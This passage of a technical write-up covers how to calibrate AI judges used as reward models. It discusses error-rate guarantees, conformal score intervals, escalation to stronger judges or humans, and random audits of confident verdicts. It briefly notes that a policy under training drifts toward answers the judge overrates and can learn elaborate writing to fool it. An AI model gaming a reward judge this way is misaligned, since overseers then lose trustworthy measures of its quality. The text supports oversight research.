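Jung and colleagues' own method compares the target with the upper bound (9.1% in the example) instead of the observed rate. It starts with the strictest threshold, lowers it step by step and stops before the bound exceeds the target. The final threshold can be too low only if the method accepted the first threshold whose true error rate exceeds the target, and the chance of that is at most 10%. The developer therefore doesn't need to correct further for trying many thresholds.

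The system measures confidence by prompting the judge five times, each time with five example preferences from a different annotator, and averaging the probabilities. It tries Mistral-7B first, then GPT-3.5 and finally GPT-4, and gives no verdict if none is confident enough. On the summaries, it met the 90% target in 90.8% of splits, as the theory predicts. It gave a verdict on 55.7% of the pairs and left the other 44.3% for people.

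*SCOPE* makes a weaker promise and accepts more verdicts. Its condition on the labelled items amounts to

(errors among accepted verdicts + 1) / accepted verdicts ≤ target error rate.

With a 10% target, *SCOPE* allows up to 9 errors in 100 accepted verdicts, whereas Jung and colleagues' test allows 5. *SCOPE* allows more because it controls the error rate only on average over many possible sets of labelled items. A developer has only one set, and the threshold it produces may well give an error rate above 10%.

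Badshah and colleagues measure uncertainty by averaging the judge's token probabilities over both orders of the answers and taking the entropy, which is highest at 50/50. With a 10% target error rate, Llama-3.1-70B covered 54% of MT-Bench pairs and 94% of RewardBench pairs, with average error rates just under 10%. Qwen2.5-7B covered only 25% of the MT-Bench pairs. With a 5% target it covered 2%, so a weak judge can meet a strict target but leaves nearly all the pairs for someone else to judge.

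The choice of signal matters too. The averaged token probabilities separated right verdicts from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.82. The same judges' stated confidence was at chance level, with an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.50, so a threshold on it would have been useless for choosing which verdicts humans should check.

These guarantees depend on exchangeability, meaning that the labelled items and the future ones could swap places without changing the statistics. Random sampling from the same source ensures this. Jung and colleagues found that their thresholds still worked when the labelled answers and the new ones came from different chatbots. Reinforcement learning is harder because the policy moves towards answers that the judge overrates. A threshold fitted before training may fail during it, so the developer needs fresh labels on the policy's current answers.

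The guarantees also apply only to accepted verdicts as a whole. If a judge accepts 900 verdicts on chat answers with 5% errors and 100 on maths answers with 55% errors, its overall error rate is 10%. It meets the target even though most of its accepted maths verdicts are wrong. "Error" here means disagreement with whoever supplied the labels, so a guarantee based on the untrained raters in the earlier medicine example would not cover whether the dose was right.

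Before sending an uncertain item to a person, a system can look for more evidence. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a judge that first checks factual answers without searching the web. If the judgment is too uncertain, the judge searches the web and tries again with a second threshold. If the new judgment is still too uncertain, the judge leaves the item for a person. With a 20% error target, this method raised the coverage of a Qwen3-8B judge from 7% to 82% on the NQ-Open question set and from 5% to 74% on HotpotQA.

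Not all of that gain came from the search results. Coverage still reached 57% when the HotpotQA judge got the second prompt with the search results left blank. Retrieval also made the judge less certain on 14 to 29% of items, depending on the dataset, often because the results were only partly relevant or contradicted each other.

The proof for this method covers thresholds fixed in advance, but Badshah and colleagues picked theirs by searching over many pairs of thresholds. A strict correction for the search cuts coverage from 82% to 5% on NQ-Open and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA. They consider the correction far too conservative, since neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same items, and the observed error rates stayed below the target without it. A developer who needs a formal guarantee still has to accept the lower coverage or fix the candidate thresholds beforehand.

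### Intervals around a score

For ratings, conformal prediction produces an interval that should contain the human score with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In its simplest form, the developer takes 99 labelled items, computes how far the judge's score was from the human score on each, and sorts these errors. If the 90th smallest error is 0.8, the interval for a new item is the judge's score plus or minus 0.8. The new item's error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest. With n labelled items and a permitted miss rate of α, the developer uses the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

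This interval has the same width for every item. In *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested nine methods that use the judge's logits for the possible scores to make some intervals wider than others. The target for all nine was 90% coverage, meaning that 90% of the intervals should contain the human score. These are some of the results for GPT-4o mini on scales from 1 to 5.

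| What the judge rated | Method | Average width | Intervals containing the human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of summaries | Quantile regression | 1.15 | 94% |
| Coherence of summaries | Quantile regression | 2.87 | 93% |
| Reasoning on DROP questions | Quantile regression | 3.82 | 97% |
| Reasoning on DROP questions | Histogram | 1.86 | 69% |

The widest possible interval on this scale is 4 points, so an interval of 3.82 rules out almost nothing. The histogram method gave much narrower intervals but missed the human score almost a third of the time. A miss rate that high suggests that the proof's conditions didn't hold. DROP had only about 200 rated items, and half of them were used for calibration.

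If human scores are always whole numbers, the developer can trim each interval to the whole numbers inside it without losing coverage. For example, an interval from 2.2 to 3.9 would then contain only 3. Sheng and colleagues also suggest widening that interval to 2–4 as a precaution when there are few labelled items.

A developer who uses several judges can merge their intervals. Liu (2026), in *Robust Conformal Consensus*, averages the lower ends and the upper ends separately, giving more weight to judges that have been more reliable. Averaging breaks the original guarantee, so Liu restores it by using a separate set of labelled items to adjust the merged interval. The proof requires that the weights be fixed in advance and that new items come from the same source as the labelled ones.

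Wide intervals can help an overseer find doubtful scores, but they don't separate disagreement from ignorance.

### A cheap judge backed by an expensive one

*JEV-as-a-Judge* tests escalation with much newer models. Li, Miao and colleagues used JEV as the first judge and GPT-6 Astra as the second. JEV judged each pair of answers in both orders, and the system accepted its verdict if the averaged probability reached 0.9. They chose this threshold using 96 labelled pairs, before looking at any results on the 1,610 test pairs.

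| | RewardBench (1,340 pairs) | JudgeBench (270 pairs) | All 1,610 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV alone, accuracy | 92.8% | 81.3% | 90.9% |
| GPT-6 alone, accuracy | 92.4% | 93.0% | 92.5% |
| JEV with escalation, accuracy | 93.7% | 92.2% | 93.4% |
| Pairs escalated | 24.8% | 64.8% | 31.5% |
| JEV's errors that were escalated | 82% | 90% | 85% |
| Cost compared with GPT-6 alone | 27% | 67% | 41% |

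Escalating about 31% of the pairs from JEV to GPT-6 raised accuracy 0.9 points above that of GPT-6 alone, for 41% of the fee. The combination can beat GPT-6 because the two judges make different mistakes. On the full set of 1,500 RewardBench pairs, JEV was right on 60 that GPT-6 got wrong and wrong on 54 that GPT-6 got right. JEV's uncertainty tends to be higher when its verdict is wrong, so escalation corrects many of its errors while keeping most of its correct verdicts.

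Wrong benchmark labels may account for some of this small advantage. A team member who could not see the labels or the verdicts reviewed 29 RewardBench pairs on which the judges disagreed, and agreed with GPT-6 on 17 and with JEV on 5. The evidence that the combined system costs less is stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate. In a live rerun on 510 of the pairs, it cost 57% as much as GPT-6 and was 0.6 points less accurate, a difference that could be due to chance.

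The right threshold depends on the task and on the second judge. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the second judge, the same procedure gave a threshold of 0.7, which lowered accuracy on JudgeBench by 4.8 points. Only 32 of the 96 labelled pairs came from that benchmark, so the easier RewardBench pairs mostly determined the threshold.

Li, Miao and colleagues therefore recommend a more cautious rule. For each labelled item, let d be 1 if escalation gives the right verdict and the second judge alone would be wrong, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 otherwise. The developer takes the lowest threshold for which

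average of d − 1.645 × (standard deviation of d) / √n ≥ −0.02,

where n is the number of labelled items. This requires even a pessimistic estimate of the loss to stay within two percentage points. In simulations, a rule that used only the average of d lost more than two points in 40 to 50% of cases, however many labels it had. The cautious rule did so in about 5% of cases with roughly 100 labels, and in fewer than 1% when each benchmark had its own threshold.

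They then tried the cautious rule on two new sets of questions with objectively right answers. On the 570 test pairs, JEV alone was right 76.1% of the time and GPT-6 90.2%. They used 100 labelled pairs from each set to choose the thresholds under the rule, which were 0.95 and 0.99. The combined system matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but it escalated 74% of the pairs and saved only a quarter of the fee, because the possible saving is limited by how many pairs the first judge gets right with confidence.

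JEV's confidence was less useful when the worse answer was more elaborate. On RM-Bench, which presents the same content in different styles, JEV's confidence had an AUROC of 0.84 for spotting its errors when both answers had the same style, and 0.76 when the wrong answer was more elaborate. On pairs with a more elaborate wrong answer, JEV was wrong 7.9% of the time when its confidence was at least 90%. A confidence threshold of 0.99 would have matched GPT-6 on this group of pairs, but would have escalated 76% of them. This is worrying for a reward judge, because a policy can learn to write elaborately more easily than it can learn to be right.

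Escalation failed on general responses that the judge had to check for false claims without reference text. JEV agreed with the human labels on only 53.5% of them, though its average confidence was 0.91, and its confidence did not predict its errors. GPT-5.4 agreed on only 56.0%, so escalating to it would have helped little.

If the second judge is a person, even a good threshold may escalate more verdicts than they can check. At the 31% rate above, 100,000 verdicts would require over 30,000 human checks. An overseer who can do only 1,000 needs a way to rank the uncertain items.

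### Where another label helps

The natural ranking, which puts the items with the widest score distributions first, will send reviewers some items whose distributions are wide because people disagree about them. Another opinion won't settle those items. When Jung and colleagues collected three to five human votes on each pair in one of their tests, an average of 81.5% of people sided with the majority on the pairs their system left for people to judge, compared with 90.2% on the pairs it judged itself.

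Lail separates disagreement from ignorance using entropy, a measure of spread equal to −Σ p_k log p_k. It is zero when one score is certain and highest when all scores are equally likely. Suppose the judge is unsure what share of raters would choose each score. Then

entropy of the predicted distribution = expected entropy of the raters' distribution + ignorance.

The first term on the right is disagreement uncertainty, the spread that would remain on average if the judge knew the raters' true shares. The second is the mutual information between the next rating and those shares, or how much one more rating should reveal about them.

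To calculate the two terms, Lail needs to know how strongly to believe the judge's prediction. The answer is to treat the prediction as if it were a number of extra labels, called trust. If trust is 4 and the judge predicts that half of the raters will approve, the prediction counts as two imaginary approvals and two imaginary rejections. Real labels are added to these counts:

α_k = trust × predicted share of score k + number of real labels with score k.

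The α values define a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about shares that add up to 1. The updated prediction for score k is α_k divided by the sum of all α values. That sum is the total evidence, measured in labels.

Take two answers, C and D, which raters can only approve or reject. The judge predicts an even split on both, with a trust of 2. Nobody has rated C, so its α values are both 1. Eighteen people have rated D and split 9 to 9, so its α values are both 10. Both predictions are 50/50, so both have an entropy of log 2, or 0.693.

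When both α values equal a, the expected entropy of the raters' distribution is 1/(a + 1) + 1/(a + 2) + … + 1/(2a). This is 1/2 for C and 1/11 + 1/12 + … + 1/20, or 0.669, for D. The rest of each answer's total entropy is due to ignorance. The table also includes an answer E, with α values of 1 and 9.

| Answer | Evidence, in labels | Predicted split | Total entropy | Disagreement | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
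| C | 2 | 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| D | 20 | 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.669 | 0.024 |
| E | 10 | 10/90 | 0.325 | 0.283 | 0.042 |

One more approval would move the prediction for C from 50% to 67%, but the prediction for D only from 50% to 52%. Under Lail's formula for the value of a label, the expected fall in squared error is 49 times as large for C as for D. Total entropy is the same for both answers, and ranking by it would put D far above E even though a label on E would be more useful.

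The trust values come from a regression on labels the developer already has. The inputs include the judge's stated confidence, how much the judge's prediction changes when the prompt is reworded, and how similar the item is to ones people have labelled. The regression affects only how much the judge's prediction counts, not the prediction itself.

### Two tests of the split

Lail first tested the method on the 500 dice described earlier, and it separated ignorance from disagreement fairly well. The estimate of ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the prediction's true error and only 0.08 with the true disagreement. The estimate of disagreement had a correlation of 0.45 with true disagreement and −0.12 with error.

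The judge's stated confidence did not track its error. When the description added only that a die was weighted, confidence fell from about 91 out of 100 to 0.4, but the error hardly changed. Across all the dice, higher confidence went with slightly larger errors (a correlation of 0.22). Sending the least confident predictions for labelling worked no better than choosing at random.

The second test used the 3,113 sentence pairs of ChaosNLI, each with 100 human labels. Lail gave the model between 0 and 10 labels per item and used each ranking method to choose 10% of the items for more labelling. The table shows how much the new labels reduced the total error. Each item's error is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true shares.

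| Items chosen for labelling | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest existing labels | 14.3 |
| Random | 8.3 |
| Highest entropy of the judge's prediction | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Ranking by ignorance removed 83% more error than ranking by entropy, which did no better than choosing at random. But choosing the items with the fewest labels removed almost as much, and the difference of 0.7 could easily be due to chance. The regression weighted nearly every prediction as equal to about five labels, so its ranking mostly followed the label counts. The gains were also small, at about 0.05 per chosen item on a scale from 0 to 2. Lail's planned main comparison used a slightly different score, the expected value of one more label. Ranking by that score removed 12.7 units of error, and its advantage over entropy was inconclusive.

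Label counts may not help with a reward judge, because every answer the policy writes is new and starts with no labels. If the judge's predictions are also equally trustworthy, the evidence is the same for every answer, and ranking by ignorance gives nearly the same order as ranking by entropy. So the split is useful only if the regression can identify the answers for which the judge's predictions are less trustworthy. Lail's real data weren't suitable for testing this, and Lail knows of no public dataset that is.

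A developer can still act on the simple version by collecting new labels first for the kinds of prompt that have few human ratings.

### What an overseer can see in the full distribution

Labels improve the judge's predictions, but an overseer also has to decide what to do about particular answers. If the judge can give three or more scores, the full distribution contains information relevant to that decision that the mean leaves out.

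A score distribution can reveal a small chance of a very bad score. Suppose one answer has a 97% chance of a 5 and a 3% chance of a 1, while another has an 88% chance of a 5 and a 12% chance of a 4. Both have a mean of 4.88, so reviewers who check only the answers with the lowest means would miss both. Sorting by the probability of a 1 instead would put the first answer well ahead of the second for review.

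The overseer can set the cutoff for such a list by comparing costs. A check is worthwhile if

probability of a serious failure × cost of missing it > cost of the check.

If missing one failure is as bad as doing 100 checks, the overseer should check every answer with more than a 1% chance of failure. Checking 1,000 answers that each have a 3% chance of failure should find about 30 failures. This rule relies on small probabilities, which are the hardest part of the distribution to get right, since rounding or too few samples can easily turn 3% into zero. The overseer should therefore count the failures the checks find. If the true rate is 3%, 300 checks would find about 9 failures, give or take 3, which is enough to notice if the judge's figure is badly wrong.

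The distribution can also show minority views. A mean of 4.2 may come from an answer that 80% of raters would give a 4 and 20% a 5, or from one that 80% would give a 5 and 20% a 1. In the second case, the overseer can have the judge predict ratings for separate groups to find out who would give the 1s. If they are doctors rating medical advice, their view should probably count for more than their share of the raters.

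The distribution also helps the overseer find contested answers, which have a lot of probability at both ends of the scale. The next step depends on how much evidence supports the split. If people have rated many similar answers and disagreed about them, the overseer has to decide what the policy should do when people disagree, and collecting more ratings won't settle that question. If there is little evidence, a few ratings may show that people agree after all.

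### Auditing the confident verdicts

None of these methods finds an error that the judge makes with full confidence, because the distribution then has no spread. For example, the safety judge in Lee and colleagues' experiments confidently passed about one in nine of the answers that people had labelled harmful.

A stronger AI judge may not find such errors either. Li, Miao and colleagues found that JEV and GPT-6 were both right or both wrong on all but two of the 2,332 items where JEV reported a confidence of exactly 1, so escalating these verdicts to GPT-6 would have corrected at most two errors.

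Humans therefore also have to check a random sample of confident verdicts. If a sample of 300 contains no errors, the overseer can be 95% confident that the error rate among confident verdicts is no higher than about 1%. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 checks, so random audits are good at measuring common errors but poor at finding rare ones. Sampling each topic separately prevents a large number of easy chat answers from hiding a problem with medical ones.

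The developer can also use the random sample to reset the threshold as training changes what the policy writes. Labels from escalated items alone can't show whether the threshold is too low, because all of those items fell below it. A random sample of the policy's current answers includes the confident ones, so it provides the labels that the guarantees require.
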